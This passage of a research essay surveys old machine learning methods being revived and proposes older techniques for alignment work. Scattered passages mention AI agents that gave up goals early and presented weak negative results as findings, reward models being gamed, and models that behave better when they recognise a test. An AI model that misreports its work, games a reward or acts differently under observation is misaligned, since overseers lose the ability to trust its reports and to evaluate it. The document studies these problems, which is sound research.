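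State-space models offer evidence both for and against Sutton's lesson. S4 used a matrix derived with mathematical tools, and it did far better than a random one. Mamba and Mamba-2 then dropped most of the matrix's structure, as Sutton would have predicted, but Mamba-3 gained from bringing back ideas from control theory. A defender of the lesson could reply that the state equation is a general method, not knowledge about language. Sutton makes a similar allowance for vision networks, which he says use only convolution and certain invariances. But people chose those too, and the boundary between a general method and built-in knowledge is so unclear that the lesson is hard to test on cases like this.

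GPTQ and influence functions came back because researchers found ways to get a useful answer from much less computation. Neither replaced human knowledge with computation, so the lesson hardly applies to them.

Several writers have since qualified the lesson. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) accepts that scale is necessary but argues that it can't by itself explain recent progress or show researchers where to go next. The table supports the point about progress, since most of the methods needed a new calculation as well as better hardware. The essayist Gwern reread old deep learning papers and found many that had the right idea but lacked the data and computation to make it work. Small improvements to a standard network beat them at the time. Gwern therefore calls the lesson "bitter for both sides".

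In September 2025 Sutton told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that the bitter lesson was "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and need not hold for the next 70 years. He was also unsure whether language models are an example of it. They use enormous amounts of computation, but they also learn a great deal of human knowledge from text, and he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. If he is right, formal verification is a less clear example than it seems, because the language models that write the proofs learned from human text. But Sutton treats mathematics as a special case, because a program can have the goal of finding a proof and can work out the consequences of its assumptions without learning how the physical world behaves.

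### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example of an idea held back for decades because it did not suit them. Training neural networks consists largely of matrix multiplication, which CPUs do slowly because the bandwidth between processor and memory is limited. Engineers designed most of the specialised AI machines of the 1980s and early 1990s for logic programming in LISP and Prolog. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

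Hooker expects the hardware lottery to continue because chips are expensive to develop. When she wrote, a new one typically took two to three years and $30–80 million, and it paid off only if people used it for more than three years. Manufacturers therefore design for calculations they know will stay in use, such as matrix multiplication.

Older methods run faster on GPUs when researchers can rewrite them as matrix multiplications. Mamba-2, EGGROLL and the trained encoders used in sparse coding gained speed this way, while matching pursuit remains far slower on a GPU. GPTQ and n-gram tables benefited from better use of memory. Alpha-beta search succeeded on CPUs, which most of the field had left for GPUs.

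Hardware fit mattered much less to the revival of the other two methods. A proof checker runs well on an ordinary processor, but too few people could write proofs. Influence functions became practical through K-FAC, which would reduce computation on any computer. Influence functions are the only case that neither Sutton's explanation nor Hooker's covers well.

The cases show that hardware fit matters, but not that better ideas lost because of it. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Capsule networks, an alternative design for computer vision, ran reasonably well on CPUs and very slowly on GPUs, and nobody can say how good they would have become with chips that suited them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that transformers' fit with GPUs attracted money, software and further research, which can make their success look inevitable,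 but that this does not prove the alternatives were better. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) points out that the hardware lottery also speeds up progress by concentrating effort on what current machines can do, as happened after AlexNet.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers respond to the lottery by developing algorithms for new hardware before it is widely available, which also gives manufacturers a reason to build it. Support can be slow to arrive. In 2020 Hooker thought it reasonable to expect that the next few generations of chips or specialised software would support pruning that leaves zeros scattered through a network. When SparseGPT appeared in 2023, GPUs still ran faster only if the zeros followed a regular pattern.

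Hooker has since argued, in the talk *Adaption Labs — Gradient-Free Continual Learning* (2026), that making pretrained models larger is no longer the best use of extra computation. She predicted that the leading developers would not increase model size another fourfold with the current architecture, though a new architecture could change that. She has a commercial interest in this view, because her company is trying to build AI systems that need less computing power, according to Kahn in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million* (2026). Drawing on one of Hooker's papers, Dubach writes in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (2026) that leading laboratories are adding classical symbolic tools that run on CPUs. If so, hybrids like those used in formal verification may become more common.

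### Revivals that fell short

The table includes only the eight methods that came back. It would look the same whether researchers had tried to revive ten old methods or a thousand, so we can't use it to estimate how often revivals succeed. We also can't conclude from it that the changes in the third column caused the successes, because failed attempts may have involved similar changes. Even these eight methods did badly at some tasks. Evolution strategies, for example, did badly at training a language model from scratch.

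Forward-only training revisits the idea of training each layer separately, which removes the backward pass through the whole network. Its supporters have usually argued from counts of arithmetic operations that this saves resources. In *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation*, Spyra and Dzwinel (2025) instead measured the power use of an Nvidia A100 GPU five times a second. They compared three forward-only algorithms with carefully tuned backpropagation in almost 1,000 training runs on four sets of small images.

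Two of the algorithms were clearly worse than backpropagation. Forward-Forward, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, used 4.1 to 6.3 times as much energy and was slightly less accurate. Cascaded Forward used 3.0 to 7.1 times as much energy, and its accuracy was 17 to 19 points lower on the two harder datasets.

The third, Mono-Forward, had mixed results. It gives each layer its own small classifier, trains that layer and then freezes it. With the same number of passes through the data, it used 12.5 to 19.9 per cent less energy than backpropagation on the larger networks and about a quarter less memory. When both methods trained until they stopped improving, Mono-Forward was 3.9 points more accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. But it needed about four times as many passes at 0.8 times the energy per pass, which comes to about 3.2 times the energy overall.

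The stopping rule determines which method looks more efficient. The networks were small, with at most about 14 million weights, and of a type poorly suited to photographs. Mono-Forward reached 66 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a small convolutional network that Spyra and Dzwinel trained with backpropagation reached 86 per cent. Mono-Forward could still become competitive if it needed fewer passes.

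The case for reviving hand-made image features is weaker. In *Feature Engineering is Not Dead*, Sen, Maiti and colleagues (2025) combined measures of edge direction, fine texture and irregularity, and gave them to a support vector machine. On small greyscale images of clothing, the system scored 91.23 per cent, against 93 to 94 per cent for convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10 it scored 64.81 per cent, so its error rate was more than seven times that of deep networks that exceed 95 per cent.

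The features take little computation and are easier to interpret than a network's, which may justify a small loss of accuracy on simple images. But Sen and colleagues base their claim of competitive performance mainly on comparisons with other classical methods. Their results on photographs agree with Sutton's account of computer vision, in which learned features replaced hand-designed ones.

### Slow code for the old method

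An old method can also look worse than it is because researchers test it with slow code. *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization* (Yang and Wang, October 2026) examines this problem in topology optimization, where engineers decide where to put material in a structure, for example to make a bracket as stiff as possible. The classical method repeatedly calculates how a design bends under load, then moves material to where it is most useful. Neural networks can propose a design much faster, and published comparisons often report large speed-ups.

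Yang and Wang studied two such systems in detail. They kept the classical algorithm and replaced only the part that solves its equations with an efficient version. This cut the neural systems' speed advantage by a factor of between 4.2 and 20. For one of them, a diffusion model called OAT, the advantage shrank step by step:

| Comparison | OAT's speed advantage |
|---|---|
| Implied by the published times | 134× |
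| Both original programs on one workstation | 78.6× |
| Efficient classical code | 18.6× |
| Efficient classical code, stopped once its design is as good as OAT's | 3.5× |

The last figure is the best case for the classical code, because Yang and Wang found the stopping point only after the runs had finished. The other system, HGTO, had been up to 10.8 times faster than its developers' own classical code. HGTO took 2.0 to 6.5 times as long as the efficient version to reach a design of the same quality.

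Results for six other systems were mixed. Two kept their advantage, including one that was about 16,000 times faster than the classical code it was designed to replace. One advantage shrank from at least 320-fold to 3.6-fold, and another reversed. The last two systems could not be compared fairly. Yang and Wang chose the two systems they studied in detail because they could rerun them, and they tested those only on two-dimensional problems, so the 20-fold figure is not typical of the field.

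The problem was slower code in the comparisons, not neglect of the classical method. Engineers had published all the components of the efficient versions before the competing neural systems appeared. Readers often can't tell when a comparison uses slower code. In 15 of the 28 published speed claims that Yang and Wang audited, the article gave too little information to judge whether the classical program was efficient.

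Other fields have the same problem. Yang and Wang cite a review of neural networks for fluid equations that found weak baselines in 60 of 76 articles, and a study of 18 neural recommender systems that could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Simple rules often beat six of those seven. Some methods dismissed as too slow may therefore need only a better implementation. Weak baselines can also make revived methods look better than they are, as the low GRPO scores in Qiu's comparison with evolution strategies may have done.

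## What the cases say about research taste

Researchers who retry an old method have to decide that it is worth the work before they have new evidence for it. They call this judgement research taste. LessWrong's *Research Taste* describes it as an intuition that leads researchers to productive questions. Research taste also covers smaller decisions during a project, such as which odd result to follow up and which experiment would settle a question.

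Talent plays a part, but researchers learn most of their taste from feedback, and some feedback is very slow. They can learn within hours that an experiment was poorly designed, but may take years to learn that a project was not worth starting. They also tend to become confident before they become accurate, which is a good reason to write down a prediction before seeing each result. They get the least feedback on decisions to drop a method, because they rarely see what further work would have achieved. Those who left neural networks for support vector machines in the 1990s found out only because others kept working on neural networks.

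### The case against going back

The equations that attract researchers to an old method can also mislead them about its prospects. In *Two rules for good research taste*, the machine learning researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso describes spending years on Bayesian machine learning, which uses probability distributions to represent uncertainty about a model. He expected its difficult mathematics to let him reach truths that few others could. Once he had learned nearly all of it, he understood "the reasons it would never work", and felt that senior researchers should have warned him.

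His first rule is to avoid research that needs a lot of mathematics and has promise but no impressive results. The second is to distrust ideas that work only in the limit of infinitely large numbers. For example, a theorem may guarantee that the average of random samples eventually approaches the right answer, but users can't reliably check whether they have drawn enough. Unless a new approach has strong results or people have a good intuition for why it would work, he advises them to build on what already works, which for him means deep learning.

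This advice has a lot in its favour. An elegant derivation can keep attracting newcomers for decades after the method has failed. Curvature was an attractive explanation for Muon's success too, until Kaon did about as well with random singular values. Deep learning also has better software, hardware that suits it and far more people to find mistakes, and a researcher who works on something else gives up much of that.

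### The case for going back

A good reason for dropping a method can stop applying when circumstances change. Stefanos Baziotis gives an example in *Inverting the Inverted* (2023). Early compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code, read a whole program into memory. When programs outgrew the available memory, engineers wrote compilers that read the code piece by piece and did everything in one pass, which made the compilers very hard to understand. Memory later became cheap, which removed the only problem with the original design, and compilers went back to reading everything at once.

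Baziotis concludes that a failed attempt in the 1970s is not enough reason to abandon an idea. He also describes a disputed return to working without schemas, which are fixed descriptions of how data are organised. MapReduce, Google's 2004 system for processing very large amounts of data, did without them. The database researcher Michael Stonebraker and his co-authors considered the value of schemas one of the main lessons of 40 years, and they called MapReduce a major step backwards. It went on to inspire Spark, a very successful system, but even this commercial success did not settle whether working without schemas deserved to return.

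Experts may also undervalue unfamiliar ideas. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) reports how 6,749 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. They favoured ideas that resembled their own, and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was new. If machine learning researchers judge in the same way, they will underrate methods that their field has dropped. Fewer people will also be working on those methods, so easy improvements may remain.

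The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because both allow an early experiment. If everyone followed Garriga-Alonso's first rule strictly, nobody would produce the first impressive result. The rule works better as a limit on how long to develop a theory before testing it. HiPPO began with mathematics, but the same paper tested the method on handwritten digits, so it satisfies that version of the rule.

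### How often recognition comes late

Researchers who study citations have tried to measure how often science overlooks good work. A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that receives almost no citations for years and then suddenly receives many. *Sleeping Beauties in science* (van Raan, 2004) measured how long the sleep lasted and how many citations the paper received during it and in the four years afterwards. Of about a million papers published in 1988, 41 received at most ten citations in their first ten years and then 21 to 30 in the next four. By van Raan's formula, doubling the number of citations after the sleep makes a case about 97 times less common.

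Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, avoided fixed cut-offs. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its peak year, and measured how far the actual count stayed below the line:

B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t, ℓₜ is the height of the line, and the sum runs up to the peak. Take a paper with no citations in years 0 to 9 and 20 in year 10. The line rises by 2 a year, so the gaps between the line and the citation counts are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18, which add up to a B of 90. A paper whose yearly citations rose by 2 each year would score 0. Across 22 million papers, Ke and colleagues found a continuous range of scores with no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, and concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional.

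This differs from van Raan's finding largely because the definitions differ. He also found a continuous range, with 100 to 1,000 milder cases a year, at most about 0.1 per cent of papers. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) puts the chance that a paper with few or no citations in its first five years will become a sleeping beauty at about one in a thousand. Van Raan said in Pesquisa FAPESP's *Sleeping Beauties* that most unnoticed papers stay unnoticed because they are not interesting. Eugene Garfield, who founded the main citation index, co-wrote a 2004 article calling delayed recognition a myth. Mir and Ausloos point out in *Forsaking your own* (2025) that Garfield's own 1980 article on the subject had by then received only ten citations from other people.

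We can infer little from these odds about the methods in the table of revivals, because most of them were famous before machine learning researchers dropped or ignored them. The citation studies track neglected papers, and a paper's history can differ greatly from that of its idea. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on the geometry behind principal component analysis has one of the highest scores in Ke's data, with an awakening in 2002, but Olshausen and Field were already treating the technique as a standard comparison in 1996. People had been using it without citing Pearson. Citation counts are also unreliable. When Mir and Ausloos looked up Garfield's 1980 article, one database listed 45 citations, another 93 and a third 205.

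Citations also can't show whether anyone could have used an idea sooner. A 1958 recipe for graphite oxide became popular in 2007, when it turned out to be useful for making graphene. The recipe had always worked, but few people had needed it. Influence functions, however, may have been practical well before they were used. Pearlmutter published a fast way to multiply a vector by the Hessian in 1994. One of the networks on which Koh and Liang tested their method in 2017 had only 2,616 parameters, fewer than a network that Hassibi and Stork had pruned in the early 1990s. Someone could probably have done a version of Koh and Liang's experiment twenty years earlier.

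One finding that does match the revivals is that about 80 per cent of the top 1,000 papers in Ke's ranking received at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. State-space models and sparse coding also found new uses outside their original fields.

### Questions to ask about a dropped method

Whether an old method is worth revisiting depends partly on whether researchers dropped it because of its cost or its results. Optimal Brain Surgeon pruned networks better than its rivals, but the size of the matrix it stored held it back. Hand-made image features lost to learned ones on accuracy, and they still lose on photographs. The recorded reason also needs checking, since the fear that neural networks would get stuck in poor local minima turned out to be mostly unfounded.

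If a method was set aside because it needed too much labour or computation, the next step is to find out which was the obstacle and how the amount needed grows. Labour for writing proofs became cheap within about a year. The computation needed to invert a full Hessian grows too fast for better chips to make it practical, so anyone reviving a method that depends on it has to find a smaller matrix that serves the purpose.

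It also matters how much work it takes to test an idea. *rTaste* (2026) uses the term "minimum viable experiment" for a small test of a research idea. For HiPPO, this test used a set of handwritten digits, and for GPTQ it could have used a single layer. The test needs a well-tuned competing method for comparison and a result, chosen in advance, that would count as failure.

Finally, an older method can be useful without replacing the current one entirely. Mamba-2 recalls exact details poorly, but adding a few attention layers largely makes up for that. A proposal to replace the transformer altogether needs much stronger evidence than a proposal to replace some of its layers.

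Suppose a researcher had asked these questions about evolution strategies in 2023. The 2017 results had been about as good as those of reinforcement learning, so the objection was the number of trials the method needed. A small test would have shown that 30 variants are enough to fine-tune a model with half a billion parameters on a number puzzle, even though in theory the number of trials grows with the number of parameters, and models had grown about a thousandfold. Gradient descent had already trained the model, so evolution strategies did not have to do all the training.

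Hindsight makes this look easier than it was. We now know to test fine-tuning, but a researcher who tried to train a language model from scratch with 30 variants would have confirmed the pessimistic estimate. We also chose an example that we knew had succeeded. Sparse coding would have done better on the same questions, because a trained encoder removed the slow search and the first small test found many meaningful features. Yet it later mostly performed worse than linear probes. The questions can help someone choose what to test, but they predict the outcome poorly.

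### AI models as judges of research

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can make such judgements by asking them to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. An earlier Claude model had written the proposals, and ten safety researchers had scored them. Other researchers agreed with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 per cent, and the other models were close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

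The human figure is high partly because the benchmark includes only clear cases. When the researchers scored proposals separately, their preferences agreed 53 per cent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 per cent after they discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements made with strong confidence. Requiring a large gap between the two scores raised it further. Some disagreements came from misreading, but the largest groups came from different expectations about how well techniques would work and different views of what matters. The test measures agreement with experts, and nobody has carried out the proposals to see which succeed.

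A July 2026 study, *Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research?*, instead tested seven models on four finished safety papers. The models saw each paper's main finding and had to propose the follow-up experiments, which were hidden from them. With up to 64 proposals per attempt, the models together found all eight hidden experiments for one paper but only two of seven for another. The five they missed all concerned inoculation prompting, a technique that trains a model with instructions to misbehave so that it behaves well without them. Missing an experiment does not always show bad taste, since some of the models' other suggestions looked reasonable. A commenter also criticised the small samples and the check for whether models had memorised the papers.

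Models do better when someone else has picked the problem. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models fixed problems in AI research and let them design a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computation that the best human experts needed to reach the same score. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models' political science proposals with published work by Jim Snyder, a leading researcher in the field. Graders usually preferred the newest models' study designs but mostly preferred Snyder's questions. The preference for Snyder's questions is hard to interpret because the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were good.

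*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant result for reviving old methods. Models read research published up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which Zhong and colleagues compared with what people published in 2026. The proposals' ideas overlapped with those in the human papers only 18 per cent as much as the human papers' ideas overlapped with each other. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to those with no human counterpart. These ratings count against the models, whereas low overlap alone would not, because few people publish on neglected methods. The models tested included small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger models may do better.

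### The price of a second try

AI can make retesting old methods much cheaper, even if people still choose the methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner put the cost of an AI agent at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. At those rates, 200 hours spent rebuilding and testing an old method would cost $800 instead of $30,000. Computing time is extra, and cheaper labour would not reduce the 5,700 GPU-hours that the retraining check on influence functions took.

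Agents do not turn to neglected methods by themselves. Chen and colleagues had agents look for ways to reduce ten known faults in language models, and 98 per cent of the methods they tried against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) followed one well-known approach. In two further runs, a second model rejected any idea that was not novel enough. Benchmark scores in those runs were as good or better, although a separate behavioural test gave mixed results. It should therefore be possible to direct agents to old methods without losing much performance.

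A bigger worry is that agents will reject a method too soon. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and $3,000 of model usage to answer the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but they rejected promising hypotheses after tests on small or artificial datasets and presented these weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half the money unspent. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, since surpassed by newer models. An agent with the same habits could easily have tested evolution strategies on an untrained model and reported that they fail.

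False positives would also be a problem. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 old methods would work today, and that a small, quick test detects 8 of them but also passes 5 per cent of the others. About 50 bad methods would pass along with the 8 good ones, and researchers would need larger and fairer comparisons to tell them apart. When tests are this easy to run, it is less important to guess which method to try and more important to know which results to believe.

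## Older methods that alignment researchers could try again

Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Alignment researchers already use sparse coding, influence functions, evolution strategies and software verification, and five other older methods may be worth trying again. Researchers have proposed four of them for alignment. The fifth, item response theory, has been used to measure what language models can do, and the suggestion to use it for safety tests is mostly an extrapolation from that work. The table ranks the five by the strength of the evidence that they would help with large language models.

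| Method | Possible use | Cost that has fallen | Obstacle that is not a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Item response theory | Safety tests with fewer questions | Collecting answers from many test-takers | New models can fail in new ways |
| 2. Kernel machines | Detecting and steering concepts | Learning features from raw data | Nobody can label a model's hidden intentions |
| 3. Laplace's approximation | Reward models that report their uncertainty | Inverting the Hessian | Human judgements can be consistently wrong |
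| 4. Inverse reinforcement learning | Inferring goals from behaviour | Solving a planning problem for every candidate goal | Different goals can produce the same behaviour |
| 5. Neural network verification | Proving that a model behaves safely | Writing proofs, but not covering every case in a large network | Nobody has a precise definition of safe behaviour |

### Item response theory: fewer questions per test

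Psychometricians developed item response theory in the 1950s and 1960s to compare people who had taken different tests. It gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a measures how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker test-takers. A question reveals most about people whose ability is close to its difficulty. The formula for this information is a²P(1 − P). With a = 2, a question that matches the person's ability provides 1 unit. If the person's ability is three units above the difficulty, P is 0.998 and the question provides only 0.01. The standard error of θ is one divided by the square root of the total information, so 25 well-matched questions bring it down to 0.2. It would take about 2,500 of the easy ones to do the same.

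Exam boards never stopped using the theory, but machine learning researchers mostly ignored it, because they could run every question on every model and because estimating a and b requires answers from many test-takers. Both reasons are now weaker. Some safety evaluations require an AI agent to work for hours on a single task, and public leaderboards now hold answers from thousands of models.

In *tinyBenchmarks* (2024), Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues showed that 100 selected questions can predict a model's score on all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, with an average error of about two points. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues selected each question based on the model's earlier answers. On MMLU, this gave more valid and less variable results than standard methods that used fifty times as many questions.

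A broader comparison, *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (2025), was less favourable. Guanhua Zhang, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt tested 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks. Picking questions at random and fitting a regression to the answers did better than most of the specialised methods. When the new model was more accurate than all the earlier ones, no previously published method consistently beat the plain average over a random sample. The researchers' own new method did, but its gains were modest. Safety testers usually have to evaluate models that are more accurate than earlier ones, because they need to assess the newest models.

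Safety also differs from ability in ways that more data will not fix. A model can refuse to help with weapons and still flatter its users, so a single θ may describe its safety badly. If every earlier model handled a question safely, nobody can estimate the question's difficulty. A model that recognises it is being tested may also behave better than it would in ordinary use.

Existing records would be enough for a first experiment. Researchers could take a safety benchmark with question-by-question results for a few hundred models, estimate each question's discrimination (a) and difficulty (b) from the older models, choose 50 questions, and use the newest models' answers to those questions to predict their full scores. Fifty random questions give a standard error of about four percentage points when the true pass rate is 90 per cent. If the selected questions don't give a smaller error, item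 response theory is of little use here.

### Kernel machines: learning which directions matter

A kernel machine makes predictions by comparing a new example with every training example:

f(x) = Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

K is a measure of similarity that usually shrinks with distance, and training sets the weights αᵢ. The best-known kernel method is the support vector machine, which drew researchers away from neural networks in the 1990s. With n training examples, the standard calculation uses an n × n matrix. For a million examples, this matrix takes up 4 TB, as much as the Hessian of a million-parameter network. Another problem was that an ordinary kernel measures similarity in the same way for every task, while a deep network learns which features of the input matter.

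The recursive feature machine (RFM) of Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Daniel Beaglehole, Mikhail Belkin and a colleague adds this missing step. It fits a kernel machine, calculates the gradient of f at each training example and averages the products of these gradients:

M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

It then refits the kernel machine with distances measured as √((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) and repeats the process a few times. Each round gives more weight to directions that strongly affect the prediction.

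Suppose a concept is present when x₁ is 1 or −1 and absent when x₁ is 0, while x₂ is irrelevant. If the fitted function is f = x₁², its gradients at these three values of x₁ are (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 0). M therefore has 8/3 as its first entry and zeros elsewhere, so the new distance does not depend on x₂. The difference in means, a strong baseline in the tests of sparse autoencoders, would not detect the concept here, because x₁ averages zero both with and without it.

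*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) applies RFMs to the activations of language models. The language model has already learned useful features, so the kernel machine can work with a small labelled dataset. With 500 examples, its kernel matrix has only 250,000 entries. Pretraining removed most of the computation that the method used to require, as it did for evolution strategies.

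The method takes a concept vector from every layer and adds these vectors to the activations to steer the output. It steered models towards particular human languages, programming languages, hallucinated answers and Shakespearean English. Earlier methods based on contrasting examples could not steer some of these concepts. Adding several vectors together steered several concepts at once. The paper also proposes using the vectors as detectors that need little compute and that developers could run alongside a model, without fine-tuning a separate model for each concept.

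In a later paper, *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), RFM detectors averaged 89.6 per cent accuracy across the layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a task based on JailbreakBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Detectors based on LoRA and ReFT, two fine-tuning methods that train few parameters, averaged 66.4 and 64.3 per cent. This gap is less impressive than it looks, because LoRA and ReFT are tools for changing what a model does and are therefore weak baselines for detection. RFMs also scored above 99 per cent on several other tasks, which suggests that those tasks were easy.

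Logistic regression would be a better baseline for RFMs. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) covers five ways to extract a concept vector: RFMs, logistic regression, linear regression, principal component analysis and the difference in means. Researchers could train an RFM and a well-tuned logistic regression on the same 200 examples of each of 20 concepts, and test both on text from other sources. They should choose concepts on which the linear probe makes mistakes, unlike the harmful requests in the Google DeepMind test, where it was already almost perfect. If the RFM makes as many errors as logistic regression on these harder concepts, its extra flexibility is not helping. A test of steering should also include plain prompting, which beat every other method in *AxBench*.

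Labeling is the harder problem for some of the most important concepts. A researcher can label a statement as false but can't observe whether the model meant to deceive. A detector trained on models told to lie might detect that instruction instead of deception.

### Laplace's approximation: reward models that report doubt

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a network called the reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model only estimates those preferences, and *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) explains that its scores can keep rising while the true quality of the answers falls.

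A reward model that knew where it was unreliable could make this less likely. In 1992 David MacKay showed how to estimate a neural network's uncertainty using an approximation named after Pierre-Simon Laplace. It replaces the single trained setting of the parameters with a bell-shaped distribution centred on it, whose spread comes from the inverse Hessian. The variance of a score is then approximately

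gᵀH⁻¹g

where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the parameters.

A reward model with two parameters might have a Hessian with 100 and 1 on its diagonal. Answer A scores 2.0 and has the gradient (1, 0), so its variance is 0.01 and its standard deviation is 0.1. Answer B scores 2.5 and has the gradient (0, 1), so its standard deviation is 1. Subtracting one standard deviation from each score gives 1.9 for A and 1.5 for B, so the cautious choice is A, although B has the higher score.

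Estimating uncertainty with the inverse Hessian was impractical for large networks, so many researchers turned to ensembles. They trained several networks and used the disagreement among them to measure uncertainty. Ensembles also take a lot of compute when the reward models have billions of parameters.

The newer methods shrink the Hessian by treating most of the network as fixed. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applies Laplace's approximation only to LoRA's small set of added weights, and subtracts a penalty from uncertain scores. The penalty reduced overoptimisation when a system picked the highest-scoring of many generated answers, which is an easier test than reinforcement learning. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) covers only the last layer, whose roughly 512 parameters give a Hessian with about 262,000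 entries, taking up 1 MB. The method can be added to a finished reward model, and it uses the uncertainty to choose which comparisons to show people next.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a different Bayesian model, and *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) looks for a common account of the various approaches. The last-layer version clearly takes little enough compute to use, but it is less certain whether it prevents reward hacking in a full training run. Garriga-Alonso's years in Bayesian machine learning are a reason not to trust the mathematics alone.

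The last layer receives only the features that the rest of the network computes. If a bad answer has the same features as good ones, the reward model will give it too high a score with low uncertainty. Consistent mistakes by the people who compare answers are worse, because collecting more comparisons does not correct them. If people tend to prefer flattering answers, a hundred times as much data will cut the standard deviation about tenfold, but the model will still score flattery too highly.

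Researchers could run a useful experiment without reinforcement learning. They could add the last-layer approximation to an existing reward model and score a few hundred pairs in which one answer is long or flattering but wrong. They would then check whether high uncertainty identifies the pairs that the model ranks wrongly, and whether it does so better than a small gap between the two scores, which already signals doubt and needs no extra computation. If it did not, an expensive training run would be hard to justify.

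### Inverse reinforcement learning: from behaviour to goals

Inverse optimal control starts with a set of actions and looks for a goal, such as using little fuel, that would make them the best choice. It reverses the usual problem in control engineering, which is to calculate the best actions for a given goal. Kalman studied the inverse problem for linear systems in 1964. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought it into machine learning in 2000 as inverse reinforcement learning. Russell later argued that AI systems should learn what people want partly by observing them.

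A typical inverse reinforcement learning algorithm guesses a reward, works out the best behaviour for it, compares that with the observed behaviour, and adjusts the guess. Each round requires solving a whole planning problem. For language models, asking people which of two answers they prefer proved much simpler.

Researchers could instead use the method to examine a language model's own goals. Here the planning problem can disappear. Many developers train a model to maximise a reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the original model. If training succeeds completely, the reward for answer y to prompt x must be

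r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + c(x)

where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the trained and original models give to the answer, and c depends only on the prompt. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues used this relationship in 2023 to train models without a separate reward model. It also works in the other direction. Suppose β is 0.1, and training raises the probability of one answer from 0.1 to 0.4 and lowers that of another from 0.2 to 0.1. The implied rewards are 0.14 and −0.07, apart from the shared constant. The calculation only requires running both models forwards, but it assumes that training reached its optimum and that the original model is available.

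In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Jared Joselowitz and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning on small language models that had been trained to avoid toxic text. The best of the recovered rewards agreed with human preferences at least 80 per cent of the time. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) estimates a range of possible rewards instead of a single one, and narrows the range with further rounds of evidence. Both studies looked for a fairly simple goal that the researchers already knew.

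Several proofs limit what any method can learn about a reward from behaviour. Ng and Russell pointed out that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes all behaviour equally good. With Daishi Harada, they had also shown in 1999 that adding a bonus for entering each state and subtracting it on leaving, suitably discounted, doesn't change the best behaviour, so infinitely many rewards fit the same actions.

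In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a stronger result for agents that may plan badly. A parent who loses at chess to a child may be a poor player who wants to win or a good player who wants the child to win. We can't tell which from behaviour alone, and they showed that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Watching the parent play a stranger would help, but drawing a conclusion would still require some assumption about how well people pursue their goals. Similarly, an AI system that behaves well because of its goals can produce the same transcripts as one that behaves well because it expects a test.

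Researchers could test whether inverse reinforcement learning is useful despite these limits by training 20 small models on known rewards that overlap but differ. The algorithm would be given each model's behaviour in one set of situations and would predict its choices in another. For comparison, a language model would read the same transcripts and guess the choices. If its guesses were as accurate as the algorithm's predictions, the inferred rewards would add nothing.

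### Verifying a neural network

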